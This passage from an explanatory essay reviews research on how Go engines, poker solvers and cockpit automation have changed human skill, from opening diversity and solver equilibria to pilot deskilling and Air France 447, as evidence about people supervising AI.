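*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), the same team's second study, examined how these patterns changed between 2003 and 2021. It defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner and looked at the first corner the players contested in each game. The patterns that had dominated before 2017 quickly went out of use. The pattern that then became most popular had almost never appeared before 2017, and its share rose to 18.7 per cent shortly after Leela's release. The engine also rated the new patterns as better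 balanced.

At the same time, variety fell sharply. For about 15 years the four most common patterns had made up between 8 and 13 per cent of the total, but after the release their share rose to as much as 37 per cent. Choi and colleagues also used a standard measure of concentration, the sum of the squares of each pattern's share, which rises when a few patterns dominate. It rose from around 0.005, the value for 200 equally common patterns, to around 0.05, the value for 20.

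Play can become more novel and less diverse at the same time, because novelty compares a game with everything that came before it, while diversity compares games from the same period with each other. Suppose that the 100 games of one year use 50 well-known patterns, two games each. If 40 out of 100 games a few years later use one pattern that nobody used to play, play is both newer and more uniform. The first of those 40 games sets a precedent for the others, but only for the moves it contains. Few recorded games continue from there, so the players soon reach a sequence without a precedent, especially since Shin and colleagues looked at the whole board and not at one corner.

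Variety has fallen much more in Go than in amateur chess, where Riedl and Bogert found hints of a decline, and it has fallen most among the best players. The ten most common patterns of 2021 made up 66.8 per cent of the patterns played that year by the top tenth of professionals, compared with 52.6 per cent for the bottom tenth. In 2003 the same ten patterns accounted for less than 5 per cent in both groups.

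### Whether weaker or stronger players gain more

The two studies by Choi and colleagues appear to disagree about which professionals AI affected more. Weaker players gained slightly more in move quality, while stronger players changed their corner patterns more. Much of the disagreement arises because the first study measured improvement and the second measured adoption. Weaker players had more mistakes to eliminate, and a player can improve a good deal by dropping a few bad habits without taking up the latest joseki. A top player can change their whole repertoire for a small gain.

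Choi and colleagues suggest that the strongest players adopted the new patterns faster because they were best able to work out the reasons behind them. An engine gives a probability but no reasons, and a new pattern is of little use to a player who cannot handle the positions it leads to. The strongest players also had no human teacher better than themselves, so a superhuman engine gave them something they had lacked. This explanation is plausible and fits Barthelemy's model of chess, in which only experts could follow most of the engine's lines. But the researchers measured what people played, not what they understood. Top players may also have adopted the patterns faster because they studied more, or because their opponents were quicker to punish an outdated opening.

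Even the weakest players in these studies were full-time professionals, so the results provide little evidence about how much a beginner, or a supervisor with only general knowledge of the field, could learn from the same engine.

### More complicated positions

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) examines the kind of position that players are willing to enter, rather than just their individual moves. In Go, a player often has to choose between settling a local fight and leaving it open to play elsewhere. Unsettled fights can become entangled, so that a stone in one area changes who is winning in another. In an October 2026 analysis, the team measured this entanglement, which they call strategic tension, in professional games from 1980 to 2026.

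For any position, KataGo estimates who will end up owning each point of the board. Cerioli and colleagues placed an extra stone at random, recorded how the estimates changed for each group of stones and each disputed area, and repeated this with several stones. If the estimates for two groups or areas tended to change together, the researchers linked them, with a stronger link the closer together they were. The tension of the position is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of link strengths. It grows when many groups and areas depend on one another at once. For example, if every link has strength 1, four groups have a tension of 1 when they are linked in two separate pairs and 3 when each is linked to all the others.

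Tension in professional games was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007, began to rise around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has since settled above its pre-AlphaGo level. Modern professionals are close to Leela Zero on this measure. General improvement would not produce this rise, because among amateurs tension falls as players get stronger. It is extremely high among beginners, who fight at close quarters and leave weak groups all over the board. Professionals now seem to leave more fights open on purpose.

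The starting date casts doubt on the title's claim that AI taught people to do this. Cerioli and colleagues point out that the rise coincides with early programs such as Crazy Stone. But those programs were far weaker than professionals, and Choi and colleagues found that the 2015 release of Crazy Stone did not improve professional play. Something else probably started the trend, and superhuman engines then accelerated it. The sample is also fairly small, with about 150 games per four-year period.

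Professionals do not play these positions as well as engines do. Cerioli and colleagues counted a move as an error if it lost more than three points of final score by KataGo's estimate, and included only moves made while both sides still had at least a 10 per cent chance of winning. Since 2016 professionals have made almost no errors in the first 40 moves, but they have erred on about 5 to 10 per cent of moves between moves 80 and 150, and on nearly 15 per cent between moves 170 and 190. A mixed group of engines from computer tournaments stayed near 2 per cent throughout.

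Complexity may explain the late errors, but players are also tired by then and often short of time. KataGo's evaluations may also favor engines built along similar lines. The comparison covers only professionals since 2016, so it cannot show whether late errors have become more or less common since AlphaGo. It does show that players' near-perfect openings are a poor guide to how well they play once their preparation runs out.

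In the corner study, Choi and colleagues found that professionals now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on the later stages, which they cannot prepare with an engine. If time pressure causes some of the late errors, this should reduce them.

### Copying without understanding

Professionals describe much of their training as imitation. Michelle Kim's *AI Is Rewiring How the World's Best Go Players Think*, published in MIT Technology Review in February 2026, reports that players try to reproduce the engine's moves as closely as they can, even when they don't understand its reasoning. Lee Sedol, who retired three years after losing to AlphaGo, told Kim that he had learned Go as an art, but "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art."

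Lee does not think that players have become worse. *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (장, 2026), a Korean newspaper report, says that in September 2026 he compared the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo, today's leading player, to the distance between heaven and earth. He took Go as proof that people improve quickly as they come to understand AI and learn from it. Imitation also has limits in practice. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, a summary of Kim's article, reports that Shin Jin-seo matches the engine's choice a little over 37 per cent of the time, so he plays something else on most moves.

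Shin Jin-seo described another change that bears more directly on evaluative skill. Professionals used to replay their games together and argue about which move had been the mistake. Now the engine shows where the winning probability fell, and in an interview that Choi and colleagues quote, he said that "this replay and discussion by players became almost meaningless". He also said that engines gave him limitless help in improving his game. The old discussions were less accurate, but they made players judge moves without knowing the answer. No study of Go has tested whether professionals have become worse at this, since none asked players to grade a move with the engine switched off.

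Vazquez Nuñez saw a cruder form of reliance among students at a Go school. *We will happily disempower ourselves* (Collins, 2026) quotes a passage describing how students start an online game intending to play normally, get stuck on a difficult move, and glance at the engine already running on their second monitor. This is one teacher's account, and it concerns cheating more than study. But another comment under the essay identifies a problem that also applies to honest review. A move often looks obvious once the engine has shown it, and learners take this as a sign that they understand it. But they already know the engine is right, so agreeing with it takes little skill and is no evidence that they could have found the move or would have objected to a bad one.

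Copying can also lead a player into positions that only the engine can manage. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start. He blamed his loss in the first game on imitating KataGo's style in the opening, which led to a fierce fight (technews, 2026, *シン・ジンソがKataGoに勝った夜、人間の囲碁はまだ終わっていないのか*). He said it had mattered more to build the position in his own way.

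## Poker: studying computed answers that come without reasons

A Go engine shows its student a move and the position that follows, while a poker solver shows how often to take each action, as percentages. Keith Romer's New York Times Magazine article of January 2022, excerpted in Slashdot's *How AI Conquered Poker*, describes the professional Jason Koon looking up one hand, an ace and a queen of different suits. The solver recommended checking (betting nothing) 39 per cent of the time, betting 30 per cent of the pot 51 per cent of the time, and betting more the rest of the time. It gave no reasons for these percentages. The tests for memorisation in Go gave only indirect evidence of how much players understood, but a small poker example can show exactly what a player gains from knowing the reason as well as the answer.

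In Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, each player has two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with the others. In each of four betting rounds, players can bet, match a bet (call), raise it, or give up the hand (fold). A bluff is a bet made with a weak hand in the hope that everyone else folds. Limit games have fixed bet sizes, while in no-limit games players can bet everything they have.

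### What a solver computes

Solvers look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only their own. When two players take turns in each seat, an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even in the long run against any opponent, even one who knows the strategy in advance.

Most solvers find this strategy through a method called counterfactual regret minimisation. The program begins by playing against itself at random. After each hand, it works out how much better or worse each alternative to its decisions would have done. It keeps a running total, called the regret, for every action and chooses actions with higher regret more often in later hands. In a two-player game, the average of the strategies it has used approaches an equilibrium.

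An equilibrium usually mixes actions, because a player who bet only with strong hands would reveal them by betting. The percentages in Koon's example are how often to take each action, not how confident the solver is in it. When an equilibrium mixes two actions, both earn the same on average, so neither is a mistake in any one hand. A player can still err by choosing one of them too often, which an observer can detect only over many hands.

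### A bluff in numbers

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, all five shared cards are on the table, and two players have 100 chips left each. One player, the bettor, is equally likely to have a hand that is certain to win or one that is certain to lose. The other player, the caller, has a hand between those two and cannot tell which one the bettor holds. The bettor can bet 100 or check, and the caller can call a bet or fold. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) sets out the solution, which Ankenman and Chen found earlier.

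The bettor should always bet with a winning hand and sometimes bluff with a losing one. Write P for the pot and B for the bet. A call wins P + B against a bluff and loses B against a winning hand. If a share s of all bets are bluffs, a call earns on average:

s(P + B) − (1 − s)B

This is zero when s = B/(P + 2B), which is 100/300, or one third, for a bet the size of the pot. The bettor therefore bluffs once for every two bets with a winning hand. Since winning and losing hands are equally common, the bettor bluffs with half of the losing ones. The caller could profit by always calling if the bettor bluffed more often, and would do better to fold every time if the bettor bluffed less.

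The caller's frequency follows from the bettor's choice in the same way. A bluff wins the pot, P, if the caller folds and loses the bet, B, if the caller calls. If the caller calls with frequency c, a bluff earns an average of (1 − c)P − cB, which is zero when c = P/(P + B). For a pot-sized bet, c is one half. If the caller called less often, bluffing would make money on average.

How often each player should bluff or call therefore depends on what the *other* player stands to win or lose. Someone can memorise "bluff with a third of your bets, call half the time" without knowing this and still play the example perfectly against a perfect opponent.

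If the caller folds too often, calling only 30 per cent of the time, a bluff wins 100 chips 70 times out of 100 and loses 100 the other 30, for an average profit of 40. The bettor should then bluff with every losing hand. The table gives the bettor's average winnings per hand in chips, treating the 100 already in the pot as belonging to neither player.

| Caller's behaviour | Never bluffing | Bluffing with half of losing hands | Bluffing with all losing hands |
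|---|---|---|---|
| Calls 30% of the time | 65 | 75 | 85 |
| Calls 50% of the time | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Always calls | 100 | 75 | 50 |

A bettor who has memorised the equilibrium wins 75 chips per hand whatever the caller does. This is safe, but the caller loses nothing by making a mistake. A bettor who understands why the figure is one third can see which way to depart from it, and wins 85. If the caller notices and starts to call every time, the bettor's winnings fall to 50.

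Understanding the reason also makes it possible to check the answer. If a faulty solver recommended bluffing with half of all pot-sized bets, a player who knew the reason could calculate that each call would then earn 50 chips on average, so the strategy could not be an equilibrium. Having only memorised solver output, a player would have no grounds to object.

Real hands are much harder to reason about than the example because they rarely divide into certain winners and certain losers, and because the right play with one hand depends on all the other hands the player might hold in that situation. A professional who fully understands the example may still be unable to explain most of what a solver recommends.

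### Superhuman programs and study software

Solvers went on sale before machines had beaten the best players at no-limit poker. According to *It seems that AI has solved poker* (2022), a blog post with longer extracts from Romer's article, PioSOLVER came out in 2015 for $249. In January 2017 the program Libratus played four leading specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, report that it beat all four over 120,000 hands, winning an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand.

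The specialists still helped improve Libratus. Each night the program took the opening-round bet sizes they had used most that day, selected those furthest from the sizes it had already analyzed, and computed responses to them. The specialists were losing, but their bets identified where the program's strategy was least precise, and they did not have to know whether its answers there were wrong.

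Pluribus extended superhuman play to six-player games in 2019. It won money over 10,000 hands against a rotating group of 15 professionals, each of whom had won at least $1 million in tournaments, according to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*. Like Libratus, it did little or nothing to exploit particular opponents.

Professionals now study with solvers between games. Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don’t Always Use It* reports that they memorise the recommendations for simple and common situations and try to draw general lessons from rare ones. They also keep watching for opponents' mistakes. Igor Kurganov, a former professional, says that when you adjust to an opponent's mistake, you "become exploitable yourself", which is the trade-off in the table above. He makes fewer adjustments against people he considers as good as himself.

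Koon spends much of each week trying to work out the logic behind solver output. "Solvers can't tell you why they do what they do," he told Romer. He says he was a mediocre player before solvers and then improved rapidly. Doug Polk, who largely retired in 2017 after winning tens of millions of dollars, thinks the game now rewards whoever "can memorize the most stuff and apply it". Both accounts could be true, because the best players could be turning solver output into principles while many others memorize it.

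### Testimony without a measured trend

Romer also reports that the best players' advantage over the merely good ones has narrowed considerably in high-stakes games, while tactics in most low-stakes games look much as they did before solvers. This is plausible, but it rests on what players told a journalist. No published study appears to compare people's play with solver output over time, as Shin and colleagues did with engines for seventy years of Go, so poker provides no measured trend in unaided skill.

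One obstacle is the lack of public records. *Recording and Describing Poker Hands* (2023) was still proposing an open database of hands like the game databases that chess players have. Large private collections exist. *Beyond Chance* (2015) analysed hundreds of millions of observations from online games and found that skill outweighs luck after about 1,500 hands. But it measured whether winning players went on winning, and its data predate PioSOLVER. Profits, like Elo ratings in chess, also would not show an improvement shared by all players, because one player's winnings are another's losses.

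The closest thing to a measurement is in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), which analyzes games played on a public website against Cepheus, a program whose strategy for two-player limit hold'em is almost a perfect equilibrium. The paper sorts regular visitors into five groups by their results in half of their games, then measures their losses in the other half. The weakest group lost 225 thousandths of a big blind per game, and the strongest lost 87 thousandths. These figures combine two years of play by people of unknown experience, so they show a range of ability but not whether it changed over time.

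Online poker companies may already have the data for a better study. Card Player, a trade magazine, reports that platforms log players' solver queries and compare them with the hands they play, to catch people who consult a solver during a game. Researchers could use the same records to test whether studying a situation improves a player's decisions in it, and whether the improvement carries over to situations the player has not looked up.

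### Checking a strategy without being able to play it

Two-player poker is unusually favourable for supervision in one respect, because a computer can calculate how bad a strategy is at its worst, whoever proposed it. The program holds the strategy fixed and finds the opponent's most profitable reply at every decision. The strategy's *exploitability* is how much less it earns against that opponent than an equilibrium strategy would. In the example above, bluffing with every losing hand earns 50 chips against such an opponent and the equilibrium earns 75, so its exploitability is 25 chips per hand. The person running the calculation does not have to play well, but does have to trust the program.

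Match results are a much weaker test. For years the best programs in an annual computer poker competition beat one another by tiny margins and seemed to be converging on perfect play. In 2011, researchers became able to calculate exploitability for limit hold'em and found that it varied widely among these programs. Bowling and colleagues later played the programs against Cepheus. The figures below are in thousandths of a big blind per game.

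| Program | Loss to Cepheus | Loss to an ideal opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 22.2 | 235.3 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 440.8 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 10.8 | 135.4 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106.0 |
| Cepheus | – | 1.0 |

Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better in its games than Polaris 2008, but an opponent who knew its weaknesses could have won almost twice as much from it as from Polaris. Luck also makes game results less reliable. Even an ordinary match of 100,000 games has a margin of error of about 31 thousandths either way, which is more than the difference between Polaris 2008 and Cepheus.

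According to Bowling and colleagues, someone could play the best counter-strategy against Cepheus for 12 hours a day for 70 years, without a single mistake, and the results still would not reliably distinguish Cepheus from a perfect strategy. People could also learn from its play. It followed the conventional view that the dealer should almost never open by just calling, but as the non-dealer it played more weak hands than most people do.

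This kind of check is impractical, however, for much larger games. Two-player limit hold'em has about 10^14 decision points, while the no-limit game that Libratus played has about 10^161, too many for a computer to go through even once. Brown and Sandholm could calculate exploitability exactly only in smaller versions of the game. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) point out that with three or more players, even an exact equilibrium no longer protects a player against losses, because if each player chooses one separately, their combined strategies may not form an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm therefore judged Pluribus by whether it beat strong professionals, the kind of evidence that had made Hyperborean 2009 look stronger than it was.

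### Adding reasons to solver output

Exploitability measures how good a strategy is but does not explain it. *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy* (Ganzfried, 2019) describes solver strategies as massive files "unintelligible to humans", and researchers have been trying for some time to extract rules from them that people can use. The most developed attempt, *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (Wang, Beardsell and colleagues, August 2026), used more than 250 million decisions from a commercial solver to train a decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through a series of branches. Each branch depends on at most five quantities, such as how likely a hand is to improve.

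Their method explains a hand by looking for others that the solver plays differently in the same situation. It finds the branch where the tree separates them from the original hand and states the difference as a rule. In one case, a player with a ten and a nine has bet on a board of eight, six and five, and the opponent has raised. The solver calls 63 per cent of the time, raises 37 per cent and never folds. With a jack and a four, it always folds. Either hand makes a straight if a seven comes, but the ten and nine make the best possible straight and have more ways to improve.

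Wang and colleagues tested the rules on eight set-ups of language models, which had to predict the solver's frequencies for a hand without seeing its answer. They measured the error as the average difference between predicted and actual frequencies across the available actions:

| Information given to the model | Average error |
|---|---|
| The situation and the hand | 0.211 |
| The same, plus numerical summaries from the solver | 0.256 |
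| The same as the first row, plus the hand's path through the tree | 0.173 |
| A rule comparing the hand with others | 0.100 |

Adding more numbers made the predictions worse, but adding comparisons between hands cut the error by about half. One model holding the ten and nine folded 88 per cent of the time without the rule and never with it. With the rules, the models named the solver's most frequent action in 76 per cent of cases, up from 57 per cent without them.

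This is good evidence that the rules contain useful information, but Wang and colleagues did not test them on people. Their method also used the solver's data on the hand in question to choose the comparisons, so each rule was tailored to an answer the solver already had. A player would have to remember a general version and recognise when it applied. The models' task was to predict the solver, so the experiment cannot show whether the rules would help anyone notice a wrong answer. People might learn a faulty solver's mistakes just as effectively from rules drawn from it.

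## Aviation: how skill fades when the machine does the flying

Chess, Go and poker players can study with a machine, but they still have to play the game themselves. Airline pilots let automation do most of the flying and take over when it stops, so they are a good test of whether people lose a skill they no longer practise. Lowy (2011), in *Automation in the air dulls pilot skill*, reported that industry and safety officials feared pilots were losing their flying skills. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation, and they performed below the standard for an airline licence.

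### What pilots still do on a normal flight

Before departure, the crew enters the route into a flight management computer as a series of points, each with a course, an altitude and a speed. In the air, the computer tracks the aircraft's position and directs it from each point to the next. The autopilot moves the controls, and the autothrottle sets the engine power. Another system monitors the instruments and engines, identifies many kinds of failure and recommends a response. Pilots steering by hand can still use the flight director, which calculates the necessary control movements and shows them as a pair of bars to follow.

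The crew's main job is to check the automation. When the computer calculates where to begin the descent, the pilots should make their own rough calculation, and when it turns the plane onto a new course, they should look the course up on a chart. Many airlines also let pilots switch the automation off for practice, but pilots rarely do. *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) surveyed 66 Boeing 737 pilots. In the previous month they had made 25 flights on average but had flown only three full approaches by hand.

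A pilot flying without the automation has to handle the controls, which includes reading the instruments quickly enough to respond to them. The pilot also has to keep track of where the aircraft is and what should happen next, and to diagnose failures.

These abilities may fade at different rates. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without practice. They could still handle the controls well, but had become much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight.

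### Testing the three abilities

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for the same pattern in working airline pilots. They tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator for about five hours. A second pilot carried out tasks on request but gave no advice and pointed out no problems. All 16 had practised flying on basic instruments during their training, but only two still did so, even occasionally, with both the autopilot and the flight director off. None ever practised navigating by radio beacon, the method that the flight management computer has replaced.

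The pilots mostly handled the aircraft well. While arriving at the airport with the automation fully on, they strayed more than 10 knots from 4 of 48 assigned speeds. Without the autopilot and flight director, they strayed from 7 of 48, a difference that could easily be chance. The worst results came with the automation partly on. When the pilots abandoned a landing and climbed away, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds while steering by hand with the flight director and autothrottle on, but 2 of 32 without the flight director.

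Navigation went much worse. Nearly all the pilots still knew how to tune in a radio beacon and fly to it. But four read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it. Seven misjudged the point where they should have abandoned the landing, each by at least two nautical miles, and three went below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. Only one of the 16 pilots completed the exercise without such an error.

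The researchers also introduced three instrument failures after secretly disabling the system that would have announced them:

| Failure | Remarked on a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

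The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but they were worse at working out what it was and acting in time, even though the cockpit had another working altimeter and heading indicator. All five pilots who failed to check another altimeter strayed from their altitude. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling readings did no better than the rest, perhaps because their airlines had them rehearse the same few failures.

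Casner and colleagues conclude that years of automation weaken pilots' handling skills less than their mental skills. The results fit that conclusion, but the study had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group who had flown without automation. Some of the errors may therefore reflect the difficulty of the tasks, which the pilots did without a colleague's help at an airport most of them had never used. The handling test also counted an altitude error only beyond 300 feet, so a pilot could become noticeably clumsier and still pass.

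### Recent practice and fine control

Ebbatson used a stricter test of handling. His 66 pilots all worked for one airline and had just passed their regular licence check in a simulator. He then gave them a harder approach in the same simulator, with one engine shut down, a crosswind, and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. Low cloud forced them to abandon the landing at the last moment. An examiner rated 22 per cent of the pilots as tolerable but weak. A second examiner, who rated a sample of the flights, almost always agreed about who was weak.

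A pilot's total flying hours did not predict any aspect of performance, but recent practice did. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month held a steadier speed and made smaller, smoother control movements, even after Ebbatson allowed for total hours. The strongest correlation, between recent practice and unsteady speed, was −0.44, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the variation in speed control that total hours left unexplained. Ebbatson tested more than 50 measures, so a few of the weaker correlations are probably due to chance. Pilots who had spent more years on older, less automated aircraft made smoother control movements in places, but were no better at holding their speed or staying on the approach path.

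However, the pilots had partly chosen how much to practise. Someone who flies well by hand may switch off the autopilot more often, so skill may lead to practice as well as result from it. Some pilots told Ebbatson the choice was a "catch 22", because flying by hand risks an error today, while leaving the automation on lets their skill decay.

Personal preference matters less in a study of 126 pilots by Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*. A European airline selected the pilots at random from its short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots land far less often, whether they like flying by hand or not:

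| Group | Average age | Total flying hours | Landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 30 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 36 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Short-haul captains | 43 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul captains | 50 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

Each pilot flew a simulated approach to Munich in gusty wind and low cloud, without a working autopilot or flight director. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots of the same rank, despite having thousands more flying hours. On the most demanding part of the approach, their deviations were nearly twice as large. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or years since flight school.

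The main weakness of the comparison is that short-haul pilots flew a simulated Airbus A320 and long-haul pilots a simulated A340, which is larger, less agile and faster on the approach. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), a second analysis of the same flights, cautions that pilots may not be able to fly them in the same way. It also found that long-haul pilots moved the stick more, and more often in two directions at once, which makes flying less accurate. Either rustiness or the heavier aircraft could explain this.

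Ebbatson's result does not share this weakness, because his pilots all flew the same simulated aircraft. The other study selected pilots at random from two fleets, which makes up for much of the selection problem in his. Together the studies are good evidence that fine control depends on recent practice. They are weaker evidence about automation itself, because both of the airline's fleets were highly automated and long-haul pilots would land less often even without autopilots. The best test would follow the same pilots for years as they moved from older aircraft to automated ones, which Ebbatson proposed but did not do.

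### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Pilots could in principle keep up their mental skills by following the computer's work closely, as their procedures require. Automation complacency, the tendency to check a reliable system too little, makes this difficult. If a system made one serious error in 10,000 flights, a pilot who flew 300 times a year would see one every 33 years on average. Nearly every check would find nothing, so the pilot would have little reason to keep checking. People also cannot keep their attention on an uneventful display for long, as Bainbridge described.

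Casner and colleagues measured how often pilots' attention drifted by asking them, roughly every two minutes, what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time with the autopilot on, 12 per cent when they steered by following the flight director, and 7 per cent when they steered without it. Casner told Inside Science that pilots can be lulled when things go to plan.

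Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stall warning more times when the airspeed readings failed (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had stopped following what the computer was doing on real flights and so lost the ability to do it themselves. This is plausible, but with 16 pilots the correlations are rough, and easily distracted people might make more errors without having lost any skill. The cause matters because a supervisor who has forgotten how to do the work needs practice, whereas a tired or bored one needs a break or a different display.

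Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 landing at East Midlands airport that shows how both problems can arise on one approach. The pilots had switched off the autopilot but were still following the flight director. They had forgotten to select its approach mode, so it gave no cue to descend, and they stayed above the proper path. When they realised, they switched the flight director off. The correction should have been easy, but the pilot flying could not keep the approach stable or hold the speed, and the tail struck the runway.

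### Air France 447

The best-known accident of this kind happened on 1 June 2009, when an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigators, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders in their *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night, with two co-pilots in charge while the captain rested. Then ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed on one display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight computers also switched to a backup mode that lacked the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle.

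The aircraft was still nearly level when the co-pilots took over. The BEA found that in similar incidents, flights stayed safe as long as speed, pitch and thrust did not change. But the co-pilot at the controls pushed the stick hard from side to side to correct a roll and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed and lost speed. His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend, but he did not lower the nose enough.

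A stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and lasted 54 seconds. The pilot applied full power and kept pulling back. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then fell at roughly 10,000 feet per minute. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection but did not recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, although the first speed display had been wrong for only 29 seconds.

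Some of the failings were in skill. The BEA describes the control movements as abrupt and excessive for that altitude. Neither co-pilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and nobody mentioned a stall. The co-pilots did not seem to understand that climbing so steeply at that height uses up speed very quickly.

The displays made diagnosis harder. They listed what had stopped working but didn't show that the computers had rejected the speed readings. One message gave a maximum speed but none gave a minimum, which may have led the pilot to fear flying too fast. The flight director's bars vanished and reappeared, and at times they signaled him to raise the nose. Most confusingly, the stall warning stopped when the measured speed became too low for the system to treat as valid. When the pilot later pushed the nose down, which was the right response, the warning came back.

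Surprise also played a large part. The investigators considered it a normal reaction for any crew, and they attributed the violence of the first control movements to surprise and a lack of practice at high altitude. Crews in earlier incidents had tended to dismiss brief stall warnings as false. The investigators could not establish why the pilot kept pulling back, but they listed possible reasons, including the bars, the turbulence and his earlier wish to climb above the clouds.

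Training had not prepared the crew for this combination of problems. The co-pilots had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew a stall was coming. Both had practised responding to unreliable airspeed readings in a simulator a few months earlier, but without the many messages that appeared on the night.

This accident is limited evidence of deskilling, though people often cite it as an example. The co-pilot at the controls had flown 61 hours in the previous month and made one landing, so he certainly had little recent practice. But airline pilots almost never fly by hand at cruising altitude, and his training had not taught him to do it. He may never have had the skill he needed, which would be closer to never-skilling than to deskilling.

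There is also little reason to think he was unusually incompetent. When Casner and colleagues later gave 747 pilots false airspeed readings, 15 out of 16 flew the aircraft to the edge of a stall, and half set off the stall warning at least four times. However, 14 of the 16 lowered the nose when they first felt the warning. Some crews used to automation can still fly by hand when it fails. In 2008, a computer fault pitched another A330 sharply nose-down in cruise, and its crew disconnected the autopilot and recovered manually. Ebbatson reports that the Australian investigators praised their flying.

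### Safer flights with rustier pilots

Flying has become far safer over the decades in which airlines automated their cockpits. Automation is only part of the reason, since engines, weather radar and training also improved, but few people would want to go back to the older cockpits. The obvious objection to worrying about pilots' skills is therefore that the gain in safety has been worth the loss of skill.

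The objection is right that flying has become safer overall, but pilots can get worse at the same time. If, for example, better automation hands a dangerous situation to the crew a tenth as often as before, but rusty crews fail to cope twice as often, accidents of this type would still fall by 80 per cent. They would have fallen by 90 per cent if crews had kept their old skills, so the loss of skill would have doubled the number that remained. A good safety record cannot show how many accidents the loss of skill causes, because it combines the reliability of the machine with the ability of the crew.

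The calculation also depends on automation continuing to improve faster than people's skills decline. Haslbeck and colleagues warn that an airline that restricts hand flying to avoid pilots' mistakes depends increasingly on its automation never failing. They recommend more training. A clear rule about when to practise would also help with the "catch 22" that pilots described.

### From the cockpit to the office

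Office workers can lose skills in a similar way. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) studied accountants whose software had taken over routine tasks. When their company removed the software, the accountants found that they had forgotten how to do those tasks themselves. This single case has no test scores from before and after, so it shows that trained professionals can lose such knowledge but not how often or how fast. It is a closer parallel to most AI use than flying is, because the accountants lost knowledge of a procedure rather than fine control of a machine. Knowledge of procedures also faded most among Casner's pilots.

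Pilots have to pass regular checks to keep their licences. These checks set a minimum standard, though not a high one, since all the pilots whom the examiner in Ebbatson's study rated as weak had just passed one. Accountants do not have to prove regularly that they can work without their software, so they can lose a skill without anyone noticing. Most people who supervise AI have no such check either, which is a reason to expect them to lose more skill than pilots do.

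Autopilots also differ from current AI systems in how they fail. An autopilot does a well-defined job reliably within known limits, and when it can't continue, it usually disconnects with an alarm. The Air France crew knew at once that they had a problem. A language model can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and no alarm sounds, so the person checking it has to notice the error unprompted. Casner's test with the failure warnings disabled resembles that situation more closely than Air France 447 does. But the pilots in that test knew they were in an experiment, and for two of the three failures they could compare the faulty instrument with a working one. Someone reviewing an AI's legal argument or code often has nothing so simple to compare it with.

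People supervising AI also usually have more time to respond than pilots do. An engineer who has forgotten how part of a system works can read the documentation or ask a colleague before approving a change. The Air France co-pilots had 46 seconds between losing the autopilot and the start of the long stall warning.

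## What happened to endoscopists when the AI was switched off

Colonoscopy provides the most direct test of deskilling in medicine so far, because clinics record what each doctor finds and AI arrived only a few years ago. Researchers can compare the same doctors before they had AI, when they work with it and when they work without it. The studies of airline pilots had no scores from before automation took over the flying.

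In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera on a flexible tube to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the wall while slowly drawing the tube back. The main aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor can miss an adenoma because the camera never pointed at it or because the doctor did not recognise it on the screen.

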